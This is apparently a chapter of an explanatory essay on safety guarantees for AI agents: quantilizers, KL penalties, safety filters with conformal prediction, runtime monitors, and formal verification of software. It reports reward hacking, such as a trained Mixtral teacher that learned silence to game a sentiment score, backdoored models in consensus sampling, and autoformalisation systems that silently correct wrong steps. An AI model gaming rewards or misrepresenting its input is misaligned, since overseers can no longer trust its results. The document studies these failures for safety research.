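Nobody can write down the baseline for most tasks, so developers would have to learn it from examples. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests training a language model on human text and asking it to describe how a good person would do the task. The model might instead imitate someone who only thinks they are good. The agent could also, if q is small, select unlikely outputs in which the model imitates a deceptive AI system posing as a brilliant biologist.

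A quantilizer can magnify small learning errors. If the operators never use doses below 1.0 but the learned model gives such doses a probability of one in 10,000, a 0.01-quantilizer may use them on one day in 100. The error is hard to detect because it lowers the model's probability for each real record by only about 0.01 percent.

### Weaker limits on the distance from a baseline

Developers of language models already use a related method. They first train a model to imitate human text, then train it by trial and error to earn a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original imitator. The penalty is usually the relative entropy between the two, also called the *KL divergence*. *MONA* (2025) notes that it is hard to judge how strong this penalty should be, especially if overseers can't detect when a model earns its reward in unintended ways.

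A KL limit caps the average logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probabilities and the baseline's, whereas a quantilizer caps the largest ratio. The resulting bounds on risk differ greatly for rare disasters. In the table, the baseline has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and each limit is set at the value that a 0.01-quantilizer would just meet. The last column shows the highest risk of disaster an agent could have within each limit.

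| What the limit restricts | Limit | Highest chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio to the baseline | 100 | 0.01% |
| Average ratio, weighted by the agent's own probabilities | 100 | 1% |
| Average logarithm of the ratio (KL divergence) | 4.6 | 38% |
| Total variation distance | 0.99 | 99% |

An agent can cause the disaster 38 percent of the time and still satisfy the KL limit if it otherwise behaves exactly like the baseline. The second row corresponds to a *chi-squared* penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes a training method by Laidlaw and colleagues that applies this penalty to how often the agent takes each action in each state.

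### Why imitation leaves room for behaviour nobody showed

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proved in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a KL limit can fail badly when the baseline is itself an imitation of the operators. Part of the reason is that KL divergences don't behave like ordinary distances. The operators and the agent can both be close to the imitator while the agent is infinitely far from the operators. This happens if the agent sometimes takes an action to which the imitator assigns low probability and which the operators would never take.

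Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which assigns a starting weight to every computer program that might describe the operators, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. For every program that fits the records, there is a longer one that behaves identically until some event that has never happened, such as snow in July, and then does whatever earns the most reward. Records from before the event fit both programs equally well, so if the extra instructions take Δ bits, the longer program keeps at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup> of the shorter one's weight.

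When it snows in July, the imitator therefore assigns reward-seeking behaviour a probability of at least 2<sup>−Δ</sup>. An agent that adopts this behaviour incurs a total KL penalty of at most Δ bits, however long it continues. The extra instructions only have to describe the event, the goal and the level of reward to aim for, so Δ is small when all three are simple.

More training data hardly helps. It makes simple unprecedented events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues proved that, as the data grows, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come increases more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

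Quantilizing an entire lifetime plan would limit this behaviour more strictly. If Δ is 20 and the imitator's probability is exactly 2<sup>−20</sup>, a 0.01-quantilizer would behave this way with probability at most about one in 10,000. If it quantilized each action separately, the bound would exceed 1 after four decisions and so guarantee nothing.

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a language model, Mixtral. Mixtral wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student, and the researchers trained the teacher's side to make the student's replies sound positive, as scored by another model. The teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 *nats* (units of natural logarithm) for each conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing and an empty reply received a neutral score of 0.5. Starting this pattern used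 much of the budget, but continuing it used very little. With 10 nats, the teacher did this less consistently.

A KL divergence of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the baseline does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from real people than from the imitator, though they didn't measure this.

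When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained teacher to the one trained with a 20-nat budget 89 percent of the time. Silence was at least as frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a small penalty per word is not very reassuring. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can turn an imitator towards simple, unhuman behaviour with little penalty. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't test whether the highest-reward strategies are simple in general.

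### Imitators that ask for help

Their proposed remedy is a *pessimistic* imitator. It keeps a set of plausible theories about the operators, by the same rule the Bayesian guardrail uses for theories of the world, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those theories gives it. If three theories give a dose probabilities of 2 percent, 1 percent and zero, the imitator uses zero. The resulting probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a human for help.

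If the true theory of the operators is in the set, the imitator never overstates how likely they are to do something. Any limit on how much more likely the agent is than the imitator to take an action then also holds relative to the operators, so this would repair both quantilizers and KL penalties. But it again requires the true theory to be in the set, this time a theory of people instead of the river. Nobody has found a practical way to compute such an imitator for a large model.

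*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a different kind of agent, which receives rewards between 0 and 1 but believes that a reward as low as −L is possible. Suppose L = 100 and the agent believes a new scheme would give a reward of 1 but has a 1 percent chance of giving −100. The scheme's expected value is about −0.01, so the agent prefers a familiar routine worth 0.5. If the agent values even its best plan below −1, a trusted mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

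Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent's own optimisation never causes a sufficiently simple kind of event unless a mentor has already caused one. This protection doesn't weaken with every decision, as a limit on a ratio does. However, it requires safe mentors, and the models the agent considers must include a true model of the environment. The quantilizer's bound needed no such model. The ideal agent also can't be computed exactly.

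### Copyright and agreement between models

Vyas, Kakade and Barak applied a limit on a ratio to copyright in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023). Their baseline for each protected work C is a model trained without access to C. A generative model is *k-near access-free* on a prompt x if its output distribution is within k bits of this baseline's for every protected work. When max-divergence is the measure, this means that for every output y

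$$p(y \mid x) \le 2^{k} \cdot \text{safe}_C(y \mid x).$$

A model that wasn't trained on a long poem is extremely unlikely to produce it, so copying remains unlikely even when k is fairly large. Developers can meet the definition by splitting the training data so that each work is in only one half, training a model on each half, and choosing outputs in proportion to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. This works because, for any given work, at least one of the models wasn't trained on it.

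*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can meet this definition and still let users copy works word for word. The guarantee covers only a single prompt written independently of the training data, so many prompts together could extract a work piece by piece. At k = 5, the limit is a factor of 32 for one answer but about 10<sup>15</sup> for ten. The guarantee also doesn't cover a single prompt based on a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. If a prompt carries enough information about a work, even a model that has never seen the work may be likely to reproduce it, so a limit relative to that model offers little protection.

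*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) extends the technique to cases where nobody knows which baseline is safe. Its algorithm draws an output from one of k models at random. It tends to accept the output if several models could have produced it, and to reject it if only one or two could. After R failed attempts, it declines to answer. In each attempt, the chance of drawing and accepting a given output is the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models give it. This can't exceed the average for the s safest models, so the total risk is at most R times their average risk.

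For example, suppose an attacker has made one of three models write faulty code half the time, while the other two do so once in a million times. With s = 2 and R = 10, the risk of faulty code is at most one in 100,000, even if no inspection could detect the fault. A later variant, in *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), also tries to identify and exclude the unsafe models.

Consensus sampling's bound applies to each prompt separately, so leaked information can accumulate over repeated use. The algorithm may also often decline to answer, even when all the models are harmless, if they assign probability to very different outputs. The bound helps only if the safest models are safe on the given prompt, but some *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's safety training) work on many models at once.

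## Safety filters that watch for errors in their own world model

A robot can make ten or more linked decisions a second, which would make a quantilizer's bound useless almost immediately. Many robotics researchers instead let the robot plan freely and use a *safety filter* to check each action against a world model just before the robot carries it out. If the model predicts that an action would lead to failure, the filter replaces it with a backup action.

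### The safety value

Let l(z) be a margin that is positive while state z is acceptable and negative once the system has failed. The *safety value* of a state is the lowest margin the system will ever reach if it acts as safely as possible from then on:

$$V(z) = \sup_{\pi} \inf_{t \ge 0} \, l(\xi_z^{\pi}(t)),$$

where π is a way of choosing actions and ξ is the path that follows from z. If V is negative, failure is inevitable. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes the states with this property as the largest set of unsafe states, because it includes states where nothing has gone wrong yet.

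Suppose the dosing agent adjusts its dose every hour, and extra chlorine takes two hours to reach the outlet. The world model predicts that the level will fall by 0.1 milligrams per litre in each of those hours. If the level is 0.7 now, it would drop to 0.5 before recovering, which is 0.3 above the minimum of 0.2, so the safety value is 0.3. If the level is 0.3 now, the water is still acceptable, but the level would fall to 0.1 before the extra chlorine arrives, so the safety value is −0.1.

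A robot with cameras has too many inputs for such arithmetic. Its world model includes an *encoder*, which compresses each image into a short list of numbers called the *latent state*, and a network that predicts the next latent state. Engineers train a second network to calculate the safety value using experience simulated by the world model, so the model's errors carry over into the safety value. If an algal bloom makes the chlorine fall by 0.2 an hour, the real safety value at a level of 0.5 is −0.1, but the filter calculates +0.1 and does not intervene.

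The filter can detect errors in its world model by comparing each prediction with the sensor readings an hour later. It then needs a rule for calculating a limit on the next error from past errors.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that supplies such a rule. Suppose the waterworks has recorded 99 prediction errors. It takes the 95th smallest, say 0.12, and predicts that the next error will be no larger. If the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the resulting 100 errors, it has at most a 5 percent chance of being one of the five largest, so the prediction holds with probability at least 95 percent.

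This argument works even with a bad world model, which just produces a larger limit. But it assumes that the errors are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. That holds if the errors are independent draws from one fixed distribution, but not if they come from a calm summer followed by a bloom.

The same method can set a filter's threshold directly. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) give each action a danger score and set the threshold from the scores of actions known to lead to failure. If those actions are exchangeable with the dangerous actions the filter meets in use, the probability that it accepts a dangerous action is at most a chosen value. Lower values require more data. To accept at most one in a million unsafe doses, a filter would need records of at least 999,999 unsafe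 doses, more than any waterworks could be expected to have.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much of the promise survives when the data aren't exchangeable. Their method lets the user give some past errors more weight than others, for example because they are recent. If α is the intended rate of misses, they prove that

$$\Pr(\text{the limit holds}) \ge 1 - \alpha - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i \, d_{\mathrm{TV}}\big(R(Z), R(Z^i)\big).$$

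Here Z is the sequence of past data with the new point at the end, Zⁱ is the same sequence with the new point and the i-th point swapped, and R turns either sequence into a list of errors. The total variation distance d<sub>TV</sub> measures how much the swap changes the distribution of that list. The weights w̃<sub>i</sub> and the new point's weight add up to 1. If the data are exchangeable, every distance is zero and the full guarantee holds.

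A false assumption weakens this guarantee by an amount that could in principle be calculated. The amount is small if conditions drift slowly, but it can be very large after a sudden change. Suppose the waterworks wants a 95 percent guarantee, the days are independent, and each day's error gets 4 percent less weight than the next day's. Once a bloom has lasted k days, the probability that the limit holds could be up to 0.96<sup>k</sup> below 95 percent. On the first day, when k is 0, that bound is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. After 20 days it guarantees that the limit holds with probability at least 51 percent, and after 60 days, at least 86 percent. The guarantee would therefore be weak throughout a 20-day bloom.

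Discounting old data faster doesn't solve this. If the weights fell by 20 percent a day, the new point would carry about 20 percent of the total weight. The method treats that point's error as infinite because it is still unknown, so no finite limit could achieve 95 percent.

In practice, the loss of coverage can be much smaller than the bound. Barber and colleagues predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states, aiming for 90 percent coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction achieved 85.2 percent and a weighted version 89.0 percent. When they shuffled the data to make them exchangeable, the ordinary method achieved 89.9 percent.

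The bound also requires total variation distances, which are unknown. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls them impractical to estimate without access to the probability densities. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example where the total variation bound can't establish 90 percent coverage at any setting. In the same example, a bound based on the largest gap between cumulative distributions can establish that coverage, because this gap is often much smaller than the total variation distance.

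### A promise about the long-run average

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption about the data and changed the promise. Their method adjusts its own setting after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

Here α is the target miss rate, α<sub>t</sub> is the rate the method currently uses to choose its limit, and γ is a step size. err<sub>t</sub> is 1 if the last error exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise. The method raises α<sub>t</sub> slightly after a success and lowers it after a miss, which makes the next limit more cautious.

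If α<sub>t</sub> falls below zero, the limit becomes infinite and a miss is impossible, so α<sub>t</sub> can't keep falling. A similar argument stops it from rising far above 1. Since α<sub>t</sub> stays within these bounds, the misses and successes must nearly balance. Let m<sub>T</sub> be the fraction of misses in the first T predictions. Gibbs and Candès prove that, for any data whatsoever,

$$|m_T - \alpha| \le r_T, \qquad \text{where } r_T = \frac{1}{T}\left(1 + \frac{\max(1-\alpha_1,\, \alpha_1)}{\gamma}\right).$$

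With a target of 10 percent and their step size of 0.005, r<sub>T</sub> is 181/T. For an hourly forecast, the theorem guarantees an average within one percentage point of the target only after 18,100 hours, or just over two years.

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee, and an example shows how weak it can be. Suppose a factory upstream discharges waste from 10 p.m. to midnight every night. The world model's error is 0.3 during those two hours and 0.02 during the other 22. The waterworks sets a target of one miss in twelve hours, and α<sub>t</sub> starts at that target.

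During the day, 22 successes raise α<sub>t</sub> a little. More than eleven-twelfths of the recorded errors are 0.02, so the limit stays at 0.02 and the method misses at ten and eleven. Each miss lowers α<sub>t</sub> by as much as eleven successes raise it, so α<sub>t</sub> returns to its starting value by midnight. The method makes exactly two misses in every 24 hours, as guaranteed, and both occur while the waste is consuming the chlorine.

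Gibbs and Candès found good results over shorter periods, though their theorem doesn't guarantee them. In forecasts of share-price volatility for the mortgage company Fannie Mae, the adaptive method stayed near its 90 percent target during the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed setting did not.

### Correcting the safety value during operation

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, built a safety filter that uses this adaptive method. At each step it measures the distance e<sub>t</sub> between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder infers from the new observation. The adaptive method turns the recorded distances into a radius q. The filter then considers every latent state within that radius of the model's next prediction and uses the lowest safety value among them:

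$$\bar V(\hat z_{t+1}) = \min_{\|z - \hat z_{t+1}\| \le q} V(z).$$

If this corrected value is at or below a threshold, the backup takes over. When the model is accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely interferes. Large errors increase the radius, so the filter intervenes earlier.

The radius can become infinite, which would make the filter account for latent states that don't correspond to anything physical. Cao and Bansal therefore cap it. For each calibration run, they find the error size that only a fraction α<sub>traj</sub> of its steps exceed. They then choose a cap that is at least this large for a fraction 1 − α<sub>cal</sub> of the runs.

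Their theorem concerns how often the real error is larger than the capped radius. This can happen because the error exceeds the adaptive radius or because it exceeds the cap. The result of Gibbs and Candès limits the first case to a fraction α + r<sub>T</sub> of the steps, where r<sub>T</sub> is the margin in their inequality. If a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, the second case accounts for at most a fraction α<sub>traj</sub>, with probability at least 1 − α<sub>cal</sub>. Adding the two gives

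$$\Pr\!\left(\text{fraction of steps outside the radius} \le \alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + r_T\right) \ge 1 - \alpha_{\text{cal}}.$$

In the robot arm simulation, α was 0.2, α<sub>traj</sub> was 0.1, α<sub>cal</sub> was 0.05 and the step size was 0.05. For a run of 100 steps, or ten seconds, the theorem guarantees with 95 percent probability that the error is outside the radius at most 47 percent of the time. This bound approaches 30 percent for very long runs.

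The cap also requires assuming exchangeability, which the adaptive method had avoided. Cao and Bansal point out that the filter can violate this assumption, because its recovery actions may take the robot into situations absent from the calibration runs.

Even a radius that always contained the real state wouldn't make the robot safe. Suppose a bloom has just begun and the chlorine level is 0.7, although the model predicted 0.8. The filter uses the error, 0.1, as its radius. The model predicts 0.6 for the next hour, so the lowest level within the radius is 0.5, which has a calculated safety value of 0.1. This is above the threshold of zero, so the filter doesn't change the dose.

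The level falls to 0.5, which is within the radius. But the bloom will lower it by another 0.4 before extra chlorine can arrive, so the real safety value is −0.1. The correction allowed for an error in the next state, but the calculation of later states still used the old rate of decline. A threshold of 0.15, which Cao and Bansal used in the arm simulation, would have triggered the backup in time. They tuned it to balance safety against performance, and state that their method "does not provide formal safety guarantees".

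### What the experiments found

Cao and Bansal compared their filter with three others. LatentSafe doesn't adapt. UNISafe trains several predictors and treats a situation as unsafe if their predictions differ too much. ACoFi, introduced in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026), adjusts its threshold according to how closely the safety value matches its training target.

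In the first test, a simulated car entered a slippery area that made it travel 1.5 times as fast as in training. All three rival filters let it hit an obstacle. UNISafe's predictors kept agreeing until the collision because they were all wrong in the same way. ACoFi's score stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the area because the safety value and its target came from the same faulty model. The new filter steered the car away when the distance between prediction and observation rose sharply.

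The second test used a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. The new filter had the fewest failures under normal conditions. When the researchers changed the timing of the model or delayed its camera images, the new filter completed the task most often. UNISafe had fewer failures in those conditions but frequently stalled.

They then tested the filters on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed attempts with each of the four filters under each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. Under normal conditions, all the filters rescued many of the failed attempts. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out, LatentSafe and ACoFi prevented few failures. When the camera images were ten steps old, the new filter rescued twice as many attempts as the best of the other filters.

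These results are good evidence that observed errors reveal some faults that a model's internal signals miss. They are weaker evidence of how often the filter would fail in use, since each condition had only 20 failed attempts to rescue. The replays also followed recorded actions, so the robot couldn't get stuck as it did in the simulation.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey the wider evidence in *Towards Safe World Models*, which cites 163 works. They follow errors through six stages: data, internal state, prediction, planning, action and later updates. Researchers have documented failures, attacks and defences at every stage. But results about a model's predictions differ from results about a robot's behaviour or about safety in real operation, and Wang and colleagues conclude that predictive accuracy alone can't establish safety. They also aim to identify the measurements that would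 connect these levels. The tomato experiment tested behaviour in a laboratory, which is stronger evidence of safety than a test of prediction alone but much weaker than a record of safe operation.

### Whether a guarantee needs a monitor

Hatfield-Dodds approves of monitoring but objects to the claim of a guarantee. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that a proof relative to a world model moves the problem instead of solving it, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. On this view, a developer who installs a monitor has admitted that the proof is not enough, since a true guarantee would make the monitor pointless.

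Ammann accepts that the world model may be wrong. Her *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a more conservative controller when they differ. The monitor keeps checking the assumption that the model matches the world, which engineers would otherwise examine only before deployment. The safety theorem is still useful because it covers the times when that assumption holds.

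The monitor changes the calculation as follows:

$$\Pr(\text{harm}) \le p_{\text{model}} + \Pr(\text{model wrong, no timely alarm}) + \Pr(\text{timely alarm, backup fails}).$$

Suppose the dosing agent's proved risk is one in a million and the river departs from the model on 1 percent of days. Without a monitor, the bound is about one unsafe day in 100. If a monitor gives a timely alarm on 95 percent of the abnormal days, and the backup then fails one time in ten, the bound is about one in 690. That is roughly seven times lower than without the monitor, but still over a thousand times higher than the proved risk.

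Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right to doubt that the proof guarantees safety. Nearly all the remaining risk depends on the monitor and the backup, and engineers have to estimate from experience how reliable they are.

The computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whom Ammann quotes, raises a harder objection. He argues that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because this would require a perfect measure of what the system doesn't know. UNISafe's failure on the slippery road supports him, since the measure of uncertainty was itself wrong. Comparing predictions with observations avoids that mistake, but it detects an error only after a prediction has failed.

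### When detection comes too late

An alarm is useful only if it comes while the safety value, calculated for the real world, is still positive. During the bloom, the dosing agent has to respond before the chlorine level falls below 0.6, even though the water is acceptable down to 0.2. A slower response would raise the 0.6 limit. In the vase experiment, LatentSafe intervened only after the vase had tilted too far to recover.

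Ammann describes a design meant to preserve this margin. An advanced controller may act only while the verifier can show that a simpler, trusted controller could still bring the system back to safety. The proof then has to cover only the next few steps. However, it relies on the world model for which states are recoverable, so an unexpected bloom can make the proof's conclusion wrong before any alarm sounds.

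Some errors give no warning. Wang and colleagues describe a robot whose internal state loses track of a hidden obstacle. The model predicts a clear path, and by the time the obstacle appears, the robot may be unable to stop. At Castle Bravo, the designers observed nothing that contradicted their prediction until the bomb exploded.

Filters cannot detect other errors because the encoder has discarded the relevant information. Mootz and colleagues prove that if a safe and an unsafe situation produce the same latent state, any filter that uses only that state and the proposed action must make the same decision about that action in both situations. The same limit applies to a monitor that measures the model's errors in the latent state. A different encoder can help, but it cannot recover information the sensors never recorded. In Mootz and colleagues' navigation experiment, a separate encoder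 trained only on safety labels best distinguished safe from unsafe situations, and its filter blocked the fewest safe actions.

A timely alarm may also lead to the wrong response. The distance between prediction and observation rises when either the model or the observation is wrong, as the observation was with the delayed camera. At the waterworks, an unexpectedly low chlorine reading could mean a bloom or a faulty meter. Raising the dose would protect the town from a bloom, but if the meter is faulty, it could push the real level above 4.0.

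## Machine-checked software whose assumptions failed

Safety proofs are strongest for software. Now that AI has made them much easier to produce, most of the remaining errors are in the assumptions and in how the theorems are stated.

### Fifty-one of 62 instructions

SP1 Hypercube is a *zkVM*, a system that runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that it ran the program correctly. In October 2025 its developer, Succinct Labs, announced that it and the security firm Nethermind had verified the core of the system in Lean. The announcement listed 62 instructions of RISC-V, an open standard for processors. *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026), written for the Ethereum Foundation, reports that 51 of them had complete and correct proofs.

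SP1 represents each executed instruction as a row of numbers, 34 of them for an addition, that must satisfy a set of polynomial equations. The theorem for addition compares SP1 with a reference machine, which is the official RISC-V specification translated into Lean. It assumes that a row satisfies the equations, isn't blank padding, and starts from the same state as the reference machine. It concludes that SP1 and the reference machine finish in the same state.

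This property, *soundness*, means that SP1 accepts only correct executions. The project didn't try to prove the converse, *completeness*, which would mean that SP1 accepts every correct execution.

Nethermind took the 41 arithmetic and logic instructions and completed 40. Succinct took the other 21, which handle jumps and memory, and completed 11. The remaining eleven instructions fall short in different ways:

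| Instructions | Problem |
|---|---|
| SLTI | The theorem's hypotheses contradict each other |
| LH, LHU, LW, LWU | The theorems describe a different instruction, and the proofs are unfinished |
| LB, LBU | The proofs are unfinished |
| LD, LUI, AUIPC | There is no theorem |
| JALR | The theorem's hypotheses exclude some valid inputs |

SLTI checks whether a number is smaller than a given constant. One entry in the row shows which comparison instruction the row represents. Because of a copying error, the SLTI theorem assumed that this entry was both 0 and 1. No row can satisfy that assumption, so the theorem was vacuous. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lean would have accepted the proof even if SP1 had computed SLTI wrongly. SP1 had computed it correctly, and the intended theorem was easy to prove once someone had fixed the error. Engineers can catch this kind of mistake by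 trying to find an example that satisfies all of a theorem's hypotheses.

The instructions LH and LW load two and four bytes from memory, but the theorems about them compare them with an instruction that loads only one byte. If two bytes hold the number 300, loading only the lower byte gives 44. The proofs also contain "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step. Filling in the missing steps wouldn't have fixed the error, because the theorems would still have been about the wrong instruction.

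### A bug inside a hypothesis

The RISC-V instruction JALR makes a program jump to a new address. According to the RISC-V specification, the processor adds a constant to a stored number and then sets the lowest bit of the sum to zero. SP1 left out the last step. If the sum is 1,001, the program should jump to 1,000, but SP1 keeps 1,001 and crashes because that address fails a check that addresses are multiples of four.

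The JALR theorem assumes that the sum is a multiple of four. The lowest bit of such a number is already zero, so clearing it changes nothing, and SP1 agrees with the specification. The bug affects only inputs that this assumption excludes.

A comment beside the hypothesis noted that a newer version of SP1 would make it provable from the equations. Proving it would have strengthened the theorem without exposing the bug, because SP1's equations reject every row in which the sum isn't a multiple of four, and a soundness theorem covers only the rows they accept. Finding the bug required either a completeness theorem or a test. The standard RISC-V test suite found it. SP1 passed 62 of 64 tests, failing the tests for JALR and for an instruction it had never implemented.

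The bug couldn't make SP1 certify a false result, but someone might have used it to stop the system from working. Compilers almost never produce such jumps, and Succinct fixed the bug in its next release.

Other assumptions apply to the whole project. Each theorem covers a single instruction, and the announcement listed the machinery that links instructions and keeps memory consistent as unproved. One axiom states that a memory-protection feature is off. When the feature is on, the equations no longer require SP1 to check each instruction against the loaded program. An operator could therefore make the theorems inapplicable by changing a setting, and Lean would still accept every proof.

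Gunton's colleague Alex Hicks found the contradiction and the wrong load widths with the help of an AI agent. He gave the agent the JALR bug as an example, then had it list every theorem's assumptions and conclusion and judge whether they were reasonable. Gunton thinks people reading only the lists of assumptions would have missed these errors.

### Verified cryptographic libraries

Many projects combine verified code with ordinary code. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) calls the line between them the *verification boundary* and reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries known for their formal verification.

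Nine of the thirteen flaws were in unverified code. One part of the code put bytes in the wrong order, which caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. A counter could overflow and make the library reuse a *nonce*, a number it must use only once with each key. The library also left out a mandatory check in a common method of key exchange.

The other four were in specifications and proofs. Three concerned ML-KEM, a key-agreement standard meant to resist quantum computers. They were a wrong constant, a missing mathematical step and a false proof about how the code converts data into bytes. The fourth was a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, a related standard for digital signatures. It undermined axiom-based proofs about code for some Intel processors.

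In February, the cryptographer Karthikeyan Bhargavan, whose company Cryspen maintains libcrux, gave the maintainers' view in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He acknowledged two recent bugs in unverified parts of the library. He had written one of them himself, in fallback code that his modern Arm computers never ran. He said that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. The version of Kobeissi's paper that reports the other four errors came out later, in June.

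The two accounts differ partly in what they count as code. Bhargavan distinguishes wrong specifications from bugs in verified code, and says that an older library, HACL\*, had two wrong specifications in nine years. The distinction matters little to users, because a proof that code matches a wrong specification is no reason to trust the code.

HACL\* is also good evidence that verification works. It has about 245,000 lines of verified code and only 1,800 lines of unverified connecting code in C, yet users found bugs more often in the connecting code than in the verified code. Kobeissi's nine-to-four split is harder to interpret without knowing how much code was on each side of the boundary and how thoroughly he searched each.

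Some risks lie outside the proofs even when the code and its specification are right. An attacker can sometimes work out a key by timing a program. Cryspen's programmers write code whose running time shouldn't depend on secrets, but a compiler can reintroduce that dependence, and they have no proof about the compiled program. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, although the two projects document and manage them very differently.

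### What the AI-written proofs cover

In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published proofs about 123 libraries. The proofs cover 239 places where a test program calls one of the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs rely on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

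The specifications came from *fuzz tests*, programs that feed a library random inputs and check for crashes. The researchers automatically converted these tests into theorems about every possible input, which Claude had to prove. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), says the proofs total about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines. Claude also prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

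Reusing the tests largely avoids wrong specifications, since "it doesn't crash" is hard to misstate. But it is a weak guarantee, because a library that unpacks compressed files could satisfy it and still return the wrong file every time. Claude proved a stronger property of the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library: that it follows the published standard for its file format.

A theorem about the RISC-V version also doesn't carry over to most laptops and servers, which have x86 or Arm chips, because a compiler produces different machine code for each type of chip. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a complete x86 program running on Linux. The x86 instruction set is harder to model than RISC-V, but more computers use it. Both projects work on compiled code, so their proofs don't rely on the compiler being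 correct, but they still rely on the model of the processor.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) reports that AI agents proved security properties of libsignal, the library that carries out Signal's encryption. The proofs cover much more than the absence of crashes. One of the proved properties is *forward secrecy*, which means that someone who steals a phone's current keys still can't read earlier messages. The proofs apply to machine code for Arm processors and connect it to the security of the protocol.

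The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof, which depend on about 26,000 trusted lines that specify the code's intended behaviour and describe the processor. Reviewers would need to read only the trusted lines. People guided the agent that wrote the specifications, and Lean's kernel then checked each proof against the approved specifications, so the agents that searched for proofs couldn't make their work easier by changing the theorem.

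Those 520 pages don't cover everything that keeps a message private. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs concern a test program for conversations between two people, not the whole library. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists group chats, the phone apps, timing attacks and key generation among the omissions. A flaw in key generation alone could expose messages, because an attacker can guess a phone's keys if its random numbers are predictable.

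### Whether AI writes the right theorem

Letting AI write the specifications without human guidance would take even less human effort. Researchers call translating ordinary language into formal statements *autoformalisation*, and they have tested whether the translations keep the original meaning.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps of mathematical reasoning, nearly all correct, and altered them to make them wrong. They had eight AI systems translate both versions into Lean, then used an automatic prover to try to prove or refute each translation. A system has made a *silent correction* if its translation of a wrong step is provable.

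In one example, the original step was that if $3^x = 5$, then $3^{x+2} = 45$, which is correct because $3^{x+2}$ is nine times $3^x$. The altered step changed 45 to 51. A system called Kimina translated the original with x as a real number, but made x a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) in the altered version. The powers of 3 are then 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on, none of which is 5, so the hypothesis is never true and the false claim becomes provable. The resulting theorem is vacuous, like the one about SLTI, but here the error came from Kimina's translation rather than from a person's copying.

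All four systems trained specifically for translation silently corrected many wrong steps, and those that handled correct steps best were the most likely to do this. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, silently corrected wrong steps much less often. The test can only underestimate the problem. A system that translated every correct step as "0 = 0" and every wrong step as "0 = 1" would get a perfect score, although its output would have nothing to do with the original mathematics.

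Requiring a formal translation to compile can lead a system to silently correct errors in the original. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and revises each translation until it compiles. Experts judged the translations unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In twelve cases, the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes didn't match. Such a product can't be written in Lean, so the system fixed the mistake to make the translation compile, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning.

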